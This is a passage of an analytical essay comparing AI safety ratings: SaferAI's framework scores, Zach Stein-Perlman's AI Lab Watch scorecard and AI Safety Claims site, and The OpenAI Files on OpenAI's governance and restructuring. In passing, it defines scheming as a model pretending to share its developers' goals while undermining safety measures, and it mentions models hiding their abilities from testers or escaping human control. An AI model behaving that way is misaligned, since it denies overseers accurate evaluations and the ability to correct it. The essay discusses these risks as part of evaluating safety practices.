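The steps are smaller at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision than grading the middle. They also score "we may" lower than "we will". For instance, xAI lists in some detail the test results it might share, but introduces the list with "we may publish", and SaferAI gives it 25%. On a related criterion, whether outside evaluators can report their findings without interference, xAI makes no commitment and gets 0%. These two criteria form a group, with weights of 85% and 15%, so the group scores 0.85 × 25 + 0.15 × 0, or about 21%. SaferAI combines most scores this way, up to and including the total. For a few criteria, it instead takes the higher of two scores because a company can reach the same goal by different routes, such as testing a model thoroughly itself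 or having outsiders do it.

In the full definitions of these steps, a company's implementation "appears thorough" at 75% and is "exemplary" at 100%, although the scorers see only what the company has written. Semafor told its readers in July 2025 that 100% meant a company had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion, which is a natural but incorrect reading of the scale.

One researcher first scored the criteria for identification, analysis and treatment, and a second scored those for governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria. The team wrote more than 100,000 words to explain the 780 scores, 65 for each of the 12 companies, on frameworks that total little more than 100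 pages.

Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. In describing their process, they don't report how often the scorers disagreed at first, which would have helped readers judge how much a different team's scores might vary. But readers who doubt a score can look up the passage it is based on and challenge it.

### The scores and the 54% ceiling

The table gives the scores from Stelling and colleagues, with governance first among the four dimensions.

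| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
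| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **39%** |

Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company released version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. A new score could be higher or lower. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions tied each level of capability to required safeguards and a promise to pause, a structure that scores well under SaferAI's criteria. Anthropic loosened this on the grounds that overall risk depends on what every developer does. But version 3.4 has a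 long section on external review, which might raise its audit score. Google DeepMind and Meta also replaced their frameworks in April 2026, so three of the five highest scores in the table are for versions no longer in force.

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matches the best of its peers on every criterion. It is 54%, three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could do much better without inventing anything. This is hard to dispute for any single provision, since at least one company has already adopted it, but it is less certain that one company could adopt all of them together. Scoring errors also inflate the ceiling, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select those where the scorers were generous. If all twelve companies deserve 25% on a criterion but the scorers mistakenly give one of them 50%,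 the ceiling for that criterion doubles while the median stays at 25%.

The ceiling is more useful for comparing dimensions. It is 55 percentage points above the median in governance, but only 22 points above it in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy good governance from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing risks from AI don't exist yet. If so, most companies could improve their governance provisions now.

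No company scores above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk it hasn't already listed. Every company scores below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it uses words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks give little reason for leaving out particular risks. Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) score highest on risk modelling because they publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways. One of Meta's scenarios describes a model that breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help.

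Small differences in the table mean little. Averaging the four dimension scores puts Anthropic about one point ahead of OpenAI. Raising a company's score from 25% to 50% on one of the two audit criteria adds 0.6 points to its total, so two such changes could reverse the order. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is even smaller.

G42's third place needs more caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it makes the score hard to interpret. G42 comes second on governance, ahead of OpenAI, but the ratings assess the written framework, so a company whose future graders helped draft it should score well. Leaving G42 out would not change the overall median, though it might lower the ceiling.

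The scope of Cohere's framework at least partly explains its last place, with a score of 8%. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere explicitly excludes self-replicating models and nuclear weapons because it considers the research on them immature. SaferAI bases its criteria on the assumption that a framework is mainly about catastrophic risk, so Cohere was unlikely to score well. Readers who share SaferAI's concerns will see the result as fair, but a customer can learn very little from it about whether Cohere's product leaks medical records.

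### What counts as governance

Twenty of the criteria cover risk governance, and those within each group count equally. The Future of Life Institute published the weights for this dimension in July 2025, in a table of SaferAI's scores for five companies. SaferAI kept the same weights for the paper.

| Group | Share of governance score | Criteria | Each criterion's share of the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
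| Decision-making | 25% | Risk owners; management risk committee; go/no-go protocol; escalation procedures for incidents | 1.6% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | Executive risk officer; advisory committee; system for tracking risks; people who can challenge management; risk reporting to senior management and the board; central risk function | 0.8% |
| Audit | 20% | Internal audit; external auditors | 2.5% |
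| Oversight | 20% | Board risk committee; other governing bodies | 2.5% |
| Culture | 10% | Tone from the top; risk culture; speak-up culture | 0.8% |
| Transparency | 5% | Reporting on risks; reporting on governance structure; sharing information with peers and governments | 0.4% |

A risk owner is a person responsible for one particular risk, such as misuse of the model in cyberattacks. A central risk function is a department that oversees all of the company's risks. An internal audit function checks whether the rest of the company is following the rules.

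Many of these posts and committees are missing from the frameworks. The median score for an executive risk officer is 0%, and only Anthropic describes a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies get 0% for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues point out that in other high-risk industries such checks help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

As the last column shows, the go/no-go protocol makes up only about 1.6% of the overall score, less than the 2.5% for external auditors. The difference comes from dividing one group into four criteria and the other into two, so SaferAI may not have intended it. A company could improve its total more by promising an outside audit than by explaining equally well how it decides whether to release a model.

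The go/no-go criterion also covers only whether a company has defined a protocol. A framework could score well even if it lets the chief executive ignore the safety team, as long as the procedure is clear. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 90% for having a committee that advises management. None of the 20 criteria directly measures whether such advice is binding.

### Working out a decision-making score

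SaferAI's July 2025 scores for decision-making show how much depends on the choice of weights. Each company's score is the average of four criteria.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Go/no-go protocol | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Escalation procedures | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
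| **Decision-making** | **44%** | **28%** | **13%** | **30%** | **40%** |

Anthropic's score is (25 + 0 + 75 + 75) / 4, or about 44%. OpenAI's is (10 + 0 + 50 + 50) / 4, or about 28%, and xAI's is (75 + 0 + 10 + 75) / 4, or 40%. xAI finished 12 points ahead of OpenAI even though SaferAI found almost nothing in xAI's framework about how it decides to release a model. xAI scored higher overall because its provisions on risk owners rated 65 points above OpenAI's and its provisions on escalation rated 25 points above.

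Those provisions matter when, for example, a model starts to help someone attack a power grid and staff need to know whom to call and who may shut the system down. But by then the company has already released the model. For readers who want to know how a company decides whether to release a model, the go/no-go protocol should count for more than the other three criteria. The next table raises its weight and divides the remaining weight equally among the others.

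| Weight of go/no-go protocol | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (SaferAI's weight) | 44% | 28% | 13% | 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 50% | 32% | 20% | 39% | 34% |
| 50% | 54% | 35% | 25% | 45% | 30% |

If *w* is the protocol's weight, OpenAI's score is 50*w* + 20(1 − *w*), because its other three scores average 20%. xAI's score is 10*w* + 50(1 − *w*). The two scores are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 43%, and OpenAI is ahead above that. Meta overtakes xAI at a lower weight, 35%. Below about 20%, xAI would be ahead of every other company, including Anthropic.

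Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody has good evidence for other weights. But SaferAI doesn't claim that its decision-making score measures control over releases, and readers should not use it that way. The single row for the go/no-go protocol comes closer to measuring that control, and xAI scores lowest on it by a wide margin.

By the time of the paper, xAI's decision-making score had fallen to 21%. The July score must have been for a draft framework, since xAI published its final one in August. In the final version, xAI writes that it will "integrate the approach of designating risk owners" but doesn't specify which roles are responsible for which risks, and SaferAI cut its score for risk owners from 75% to 25%. Its score for escalation fell from 75% to 50% because words such as "may" now qualify most of the steps. Under a different criterion, the paper still quotes what appears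 to be the draft, in which xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. In the final version, xAI may do so "if we determine it is warranted".

The protocol score stayed at 10%. xAI sets numerical conditions for deployment. For example, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But xAI also says the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark reveals, and it does not explain how it would weigh them.

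### From five points to percentages

The first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5. That month, the TIME article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported the results for six companies. Anthropic came first. SaferAI labelled OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI came last with 0. The researchers assessed how companies tested their models for flaws and their strategies for modelling threats and reducing risks.

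In July 2025 SaferAI published percentages instead: 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did worse than the year before, and OpenAI took second place from Google. Campos said Google's score was low, despite some good safety research, because the company made few solid commitments in its policies.

That explanation suggests that SaferAI's new method caused at least part of the fall. Because the second ratings no longer counted research or model cards, a company with strong research and a vague framework would have lost points even if it had changed nothing. The new method probably hurt Anthropic's score too, since Anthropic also publishes a lot of safety research. But Anthropic issued three new versions of its policy between October 2024 and May 2025, so changes to the text may also have lowered its score.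 The fall is therefore not good evidence that either company had become worse at managing risk.

Comparisons of scores since July 2025 are more reliable because SaferAI says it now keeps its method fixed. If a score drops, either the company has changed its text or the scorers have changed their minds, and the published reasoning should show which. Stelling and colleagues find that several companies weakened commitments without clear justification. They would like companies to publish change logs that give reasons, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible correction from an unjustified weakening. Anthropic's policy already has a change log going back to 2023.

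### Is the text worth scoring?

Critics can object that SaferAI rewards good drafting. A careless company that hires someone to write a better framework can outscore a careful company whose framework is short and vague. Google DeepMind made part of this complaint in July 2025, when it told Semafor that the ratings did not count all of its safety work. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this objection.

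The problem is worst in the culture criteria. In the paper, xAI scores 58% for culture, its best result in any governance group. It gets 50% for "tone from the top" based on passages such as one saying that it "seriously considers safety and security". It also gets 50% for risk culture because it surveys employees, but the survey asks them to predict advances in AI, which has little to do with how they treat risk. Almost any company could quickly write such sentences. SaferAI would lose very little by dropping the three culture criteria, which together make up 2.5% of the total.

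A framework can also describe every process SaferAI looks for and still be bad. A company might define its danger thresholds precisely but set them so high that no model reaches them until it is too late. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect this. Alaga and colleagues try to detect it with the GovAI rubric by asking what evidence supports a company's choice of threats, thresholds and safeguards. They warn that commitments with weak evidence behind them may be ineffective or even counterproductive. Their question is better but much harder to answer, and nobody has yet used their rubric to grade twelve companies.

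Another objection is that SaferAI borrowed its standards from the wrong industries. Airlines and nuclear operators had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, whereas AI developers have no comparable record for events such as an engineered pandemic. Stelling and colleagues argue that this lack of experience makes planning more important. The first catastrophe might be irreversible, and a model might learn to hide its abilities from testers, so developers can't count on learning from their mistakes.

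That is a good argument for foresight, but it doesn't show that companies can already do everything the criteria require. When all twelve score below 25% on risk tolerance, they may all be careless, or the standard may be one that nobody knows how to meet. I suspect[...]

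## AI Lab Watch: one analyst's weighted checklist

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch alone, whereas SaferAI used four researchers to score twelve companies and FLI has a panel of seven. He launched it on 30 April 2024 with a post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024). He described the project there as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people" and asked for help finding it an institutional home. He replaced the scorecard with a new one in May 2025 and last updated it that September.

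### From a list of actions to a score

Stein-Perlman lists things AI companies could do to make their systems safer, then looks for public evidence that each company does them. So a company can earn points for research or testing that SaferAI would ignore because it isn't in the company's safety framework.

He groups the criteria into categories and weights both. He explains on the AI Lab Watch site that the weights depend on how important something currently is for safety and how much signal the criteria provide. A low weight can therefore mean he thinks a subject matters little, or that outsiders can't learn much about it.

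The table gives his scores as of 13 July 2025. He updated them at least once after that, so the final figures may differ slightly. The scores draw on public information in general. The main frameworks in force at the time included version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
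| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
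| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals and undermines safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting model weights and code from even the best state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Together, these two categories make up a third of the total weight, and no company scores above 8% in either. The standards address dangers Stein-Perlman expects from more capable systems. The low scores therefore show how little companies had prepared for those systems, not that their models were already scheming.

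Anthropic gets most of its 27 points from two categories. Risk assessment contributes about 12 points (0.27 × 44) and safety research about 9.5 (0.14 × 68). Meta gets nearly all of its 5% from research. An imaginary company that matched the best score in every category would score only 29%, so Anthropic could gain only about two points by matching its rivals in the categories where they lead.

The choice of categories matters more than their exact weights. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, so their order would not change.

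### What happened to governance

The 2024 version had a category for internal governance. By one critic's reading, about 30% of its points were for whistleblower policies and 20% for not using non-disparagement agreements, while a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee earned no points. The critic also thought the category depended too much on whether a company was a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation. Google and Microsoft are neither, but the critic argued that their established processes make it harder for one leader to act alone.

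None of the seven categories in the 2025 version is about governance. Stein-Perlman didn't explain the omission when he announced the new scorecard in *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025), writing only that he had redone the content from scratch. A plausible reason is that he couldn't find criteria that were informative enough. When a reader suggested in 2024 that he assess whether companies disclose enough about their governance and safety culture, he wanted criteria he could check objectively and asked what a company could publish to demonstrate this. The reader offered ideas such as anonymous staff surveys but admitted to having no well-formed answer.

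He had also tried asking the companies. Among other questions, he asked Google DeepMind what powers its safety councils had, since outsiders could not tell whether the councils made anything safer. When he published his questions a week later, only one person had replied, in a personal capacity and without answering any of them. An Anthropic employee then sent him corrections and clarified a couple of the company's policies, but most of his questions for Anthropic went unanswered.

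In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he pointed out that Anthropic's stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust that elects part of its board, and that Anthropic had not published the details. This gave him reason to distrust legal structure as evidence, because a scorecard that gave Anthropic points for having the trust would have credited a safeguard that might not work.

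He continued to write about governance without scoring it. He kept one page of company promises, which he described in *AI companies' commitments* (2024) as unconnected to the scorecard, and another of incidents in which companies had acted dishonestly or broken their word. He had hoped to compare companies' overall integrity but gave up, explaining in *New page* (2024) that he had little confidence in his own judgments about it. Readers could also easily mistake a short list of incidents for evidence of integrity.

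Leaving governance out avoids false precision, but it affects the ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists SaferAI's governance scores from July 2025 as 48% for Anthropic, 38% for OpenAI and 16% for Google DeepMind. If Stein-Perlman had added these as an eighth category with weight *w* and reduced the other weights in proportion, Google DeepMind's score would be 21(1 − *w*) + 16*w* and OpenAI's 17.4(1 − *w*) + 38*w*. OpenAI would overtake Google DeepMind once *w* passed about 14%. At the 25% weight SaferAI gives governance, OpenAI would lead by 23% to 20%.

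That doesn't show that OpenAI deserved second place. SaferAI scores written frameworks, and someone who agreed with the critic about Google's internal processes would have given Google a much higher governance score.

Stein-Perlman's own doubts about the effect of testing are the best reason to include governance. He gave risk assessment the largest weight of any category, yet two weeks after announcing the new scorecard he wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that he didn't expect test results to have much effect on companies' training or deployment decisions. If he is right, we can't infer much from a good testing score about what a company will do when the results are bad. That depends on who can stop a release and whether they are willing to.

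Governance therefore deserves some weight, but the 2024 category measured it badly. A company gives outsiders much more to check by publishing a rule that lets its safety team or board block a release than by calling itself a public benefit corporation. A single criterion on the power to block releases would be more useful than a broad category of weak proxies, even if most companies scored zero.

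### Objections from the first readers

In 2024, several readers objected to how the scorecard treated open-weight models, whose files a company publishes so that anyone can run them. One criterion in the deployment category favoured companies that kept their most powerful models private or offered them through an API, a service that lets customers use a model without holding its files. A company that released weights could still meet this criterion by naming a test result that would make it stop releasing them. But it would lose points elsewhere in the category for lacking measures, such as customer identity checks, that work only if the company runs the model itself.

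Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw. He thought a company whose models were still low-risk should get credit for a credible plan to introduce such measures later, and he noticed that some of his wording contradicted this. He hadn't done much to clarify the criteria because he thought it would not change any company's score. The 2025 misuse category reflects part of his answer, since its criteria include preparing for the time when a company's models could enable a catastrophe. But it covers only API deployments, so it has no obvious way to reward a careful policy on open weights.

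One critic wanted the checklist to score how companies behaved toward legislation. The critic's organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and the critic said some companies had been much more hostile to it than others. Another reader argued that a company with slightly worse internal governance could still be the more responsible one if it had a better influence on government.

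Stein-Perlman was wary, because a company might reasonably support a law in public while privately asking for changes to parts it thought were mistakes, and he didn't want to judge rumours. He later conceded that his reply had partly missed the point and that companies should say more in public about the regulation they want. He also came to believe that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Within a few months he had made a page on policy advocacy, but by July 2025 he had still not made advocacy a scorecard category. That was defensible, because a score for lobbying depends heavily on whether the scorer likes the bill. FLI has the same problem when it gives credit for endorsing its own statement on superintelligence.

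Another complaint was that the project claimed to cover extreme risks in general but was mainly about AI systems escaping human control. The 2025 weights still lean that way, with 21% for scheming and 12% for misuse. Readers more worried about engineered pandemics might want to swap those two weights, though the top three labs would stay in the same order.

Stein-Perlman's critics thought it absurd for young companies to outscore Google on security, since Google has protected valuable data for decades. He largely agreed but couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture Google's advantage. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind comes first on security, with 5%.

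### AI Safety Claims

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman announced a second site, AI Safety Claims, where he checks whether the tests in a company's model reports support its conclusion that a model is safe. He wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) that almost nobody else was publishing this kind of analysis.

He checks whether developers explain how their test results support their conclusions. OpenAI claimed that its o3 model could not yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model was close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain why these results indicated safety or what result would have changed its conclusion.

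The other problem is poor elicitation, which means failing to get a model to perform as well as it can, for example by not giving it suitable tools. This leads testers to underestimate the danger. Anthropic tested one of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and it scored 21%. METR had got 51% from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there may be an acceptable reason. The evidence of poor elicitation is clearer for Meta. When other researchers reran its cybersecurity tests and let the models use tools and reason step by step, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

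The number of attempts also affects the score. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A committee deciding whether to release a model could reach opposite conclusions from those two scores.

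This work is more useful than the scorecard for judging whether a particular release decision was sound. If a company never says what result would count as a warning, an outsider can't tell whether its chief executive ignored one. Stein-Perlman's checks can show that a company hasn't said this, but they can't show who made the decision.

The companies' claims soon changed. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the analyst noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. The companies were now relying on filters to block dangerous answers and on security to prevent theft of the model weights. Outsiders then had to check whether these safeguards worked, which is usually harder than checking a test score.

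### Relying on one person

A single analyst can apply the same standards to every company without negotiating them with colleagues, and can respond faster than FLI, which publishes only twice a year. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Stein-Perlman published his assessment on April 18, calling the new version clearly better but "totally inadequate".

Expertise also helps, because a less informed coder could easily give full marks for a promise that may amount to less than it seems. In 2024 a reader wanted OpenAI to get credit for promising 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Companies' use of computing power was growing so quickly that this might be a small share by 2027.

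But one person's consistency doesn't make the scores accurate. If Stein-Perlman judges security too harshly, he will do so for all seven companies, and there is no second rater whose scores could reveal the error. He did accept outside corrections, and in 2024 the Anthropic employee's feedback led him to raise the company's overall score from 45% to 48%. Accepting such corrections favours companies whose staff send them, and at that point no other company had sent him substantive ones. The fall from 48% to 27% in the 2025 version is weak evidence of any change at Anthropic, because he had rebuilt the scorecard in between.

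Stein-Perlman's stated weights have an advantage over FLI's hidden ones because readers can change them and recalculate the total. The percentages for individual criteria are harder to check. SaferAI defines what a framework must contain to get 25% or 75%, whereas Stein-Perlman calls his scores and weights largely judgment calls. In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), one reader asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, but he thought the numbers were much better than nothing. That is probably true for the large gap between Anthropic and Meta, but the numbers aren't a reliable way to compare xAI with Microsoft.

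The project's greatest weakness was that it depended on one person's time. In 2024 Stein-Perlman had already realised that he would not get much public attention, and he expected a credible organisation with recognised experts to produce a more popular scorecard soon. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did so before the end of that year, with a panel that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No organisation appears to have taken over AI Lab Watch since its last update, although FLI has extended the project's list of safety research. The newsletter also stopped in September 2025, with a post on companies' policy advocacy. Nine months later, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter still listed it as active and weekly.

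## The OpenAI Files: a documented case without a grade

On 18 June 2025, two nonprofits, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website and report on OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. Because they covered only one company, the nonprofits did not need to compare AI companies' integrity, a comparison Stein-Perlman gave up on. *The OpenAI Files* has no indicators, weights or grades, but it makes the compilers' opinion of OpenAI clear.

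### The compilers and their sources

The Midas Project calls itself a watchdog and says it works to "counter corporate propaganda". It also runs the Seoul Tracker, which follows companies' safety promises. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for closer scrutiny of large technology firms. Field reports in *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month working on the report.

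The launch announcement, the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), mentions over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The compilers used legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, pointed out that much of this material was already public. The compilers mostly contributed by selecting it, arranging it and drawing conclusions from it.

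The OpenAI Files states that it received no funding, editorial direction or other support from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. Readers might otherwise suspect Musk's involvement, since he owned a rival company and was suing OpenAI. But the statement doesn't name who did fund the work, so readers can't judge whether those funders had interests of their own.

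A copy of the home page lists 18 June 2025 as the date of both publication and the last update. It describes OpenAI's restructuring as a plan and doesn't cover what happened next. The fullest follow-up comes from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring and reviewed the result in November 2025 and September 2026.

### Selection as a form of coding

The OpenAI Files is a self-described collection of "documented concerns", so a good safety test or a kept promise falls outside its scope. A SaferAI scorer chooses among seven values, whereas compiling the Files only involved deciding whether to include each document. The headings serve as indicators, and their order gives a rough idea of the weights. The restructuring comes first, followed by "CEO Integrity", transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

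Some of the headings are judgments. The home page has a section called "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy", a phrase taken from a June 2024 New York Times report about what a group of insiders "say is" such a culture. The compilers link to the report, but in the heading they present the insiders' allegation as fact.

The OpenAI Files also pair old and new statements by OpenAI. In March 2019 the company said it had designed its for-profit arm to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it planned a public benefit corporation that would have to "balance" the interests of shareholders, other affected people and the public. The contrast is real, and it is the page's most convincing device because both statements are OpenAI's own. However, OpenAI had dropped the central part of the December plan, the separation from the nonprofit, six weeks before the Files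 came out. The Files mention this elsewhere on the page but label the December statement "Now".

Their choice of quotations has a similar effect. The home page quotes Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, as saying that she doesn't "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work). The words "Departed late 2024" and the date of a May 2025 article in The Atlantic appear beneath her name. According to Nolan, she said this to staff in 2023, while she still worked there. The page also quotes a damning remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* records that both of them signed the letter in which nearly all employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned as chief executive, but the home page doesn't mention this. People sign such letters for many reasons, including money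 and fear for their jobs, so the signatures don't invalidate the quotations, but a fair coder would still have included them.

*The OpenAI Files* also calls for changes at OpenAI, grouped under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. The compilers want OpenAI to keep its caps on investors' profits, put its mission first and create strong oversight. Filonov adds a call for a new investigation of Altman. These demands imply a standard, much as an indicator does, but the compilers never say how much of it OpenAI already meets.

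### Would the nonprofit keep control?

One of the main findings of The OpenAI Files is that OpenAI "portrays itself as preserving nonprofit control while potentially disempowering the nonprofit". This claim rests on corporate documents, so readers can check most of it.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission, and everyone would hold ordinary stock. The announcement did not specify what kind of control the nonprofit would have.

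Until then the nonprofit had managed the business directly. Its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out its purpose, committed it to benefiting the public. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter about the earlier plan, argued that giving up this position would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the nonprofit's legal powers.

The compilers infer that the nonprofit's board would lose some of the authority it needs. A board that manages a business can decide to hold back a dangerous model, but one that only appoints a separate company's directors has to persuade or replace them, and the directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to consider investors too. The inference is sound, and the compilers were right to qualify it with "potentially", because OpenAI had not yet published the terms.

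Someone could also read the May plan as a defeat for Altman. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described him as only partway toward his goal of separating the company from the nonprofit. Most people would also say that appointing a company's whole board means controlling it. Both readings can be right, because the nonprofit would have more power than under the December plan but less than under the 2019 structure. The compilers compare the plan with the 2019 structure, which is reasonable for promises OpenAI made that year.

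They go further when they write that OpenAI has admitted making these changes to appease investors. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that OpenAI conceded in a letter that nonprofit oversight had deterred investors. But OpenAI has also said it dropped the profit caps because they suited a world with one dominant AGI project rather than many. Investors clearly influenced the structure, but that doesn't mean they would have a say in whether OpenAI releases a particular model.

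### What did the board know?

The OpenAI Files also claims that Altman repeatedly lied to board members, for example by saying that OpenAI's lawyers had approved an exemption from a safety process when they had not. The evidence for these claims is testimony and journalism.

The best-known witness is Helen Toner, a director until the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling its board beforehand, and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund (Fortune, 2024). She is a more reliable witness to what she knew than to why nobody told her, because Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to mention. Toner distinguished between withholding information, misrepresenting events and, in some cases, lying outright, but the compilers' summary describes all of these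 as lying.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a more serious example, in which Altman told the board that three changes to GPT-4 had safety approval when only one did. If that is accurate, the board was making a decision based on false information about safety, the subject it most needed to know about.

More evidence has come out since the Files appeared. Gizmodo describes a document of roughly seventy pages in which board members set out a "consistent pattern" of lying by Altman, including about internal safety protocols. The accounts are not independent, so the corroboration is weaker than it sounds. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, quotes a summary of Sutskever's sworn testimony, which says that he and Murati had plotted for over a year to remove Altman and that some of his information came from her. Sutskever may have wanted Altman gone because of what he had seen, or he may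 have noticed mainly what supported his case.

The law firm WilmerHale reached a milder conclusion. It examined 30,000 documents and found that "a breakdown in trust" had led to the firing, according to Fortune's summary (2024). On that reading, the directors had stopped believing Altman and may have treated ordinary omissions as deceit. But WilmerHale released no written report, so the public can't check this conclusion against its evidence either. Techzine reports that six people involved thought the inquiry appeared designed to limit transparency.

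Altman's motives matter less to decision authority than the compilers suggest. If the directors heard about ChatGPT only after it launched, they could not have stopped the launch, whether Altman had deceived them or simply not thought to tell them. Showing this requires only a reliable account of when they found out. The compilers made a broader claim, which also requires proof of intent.

### The demands and the structure of October 2025

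OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, called this the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

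Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) is less flattering but agrees on much of the substance. According to the statement, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. The table compares the main demands in the Files with the result.

| Demand | Structure adopted in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Keep the profit caps | OpenAI removed them. The foundation received a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
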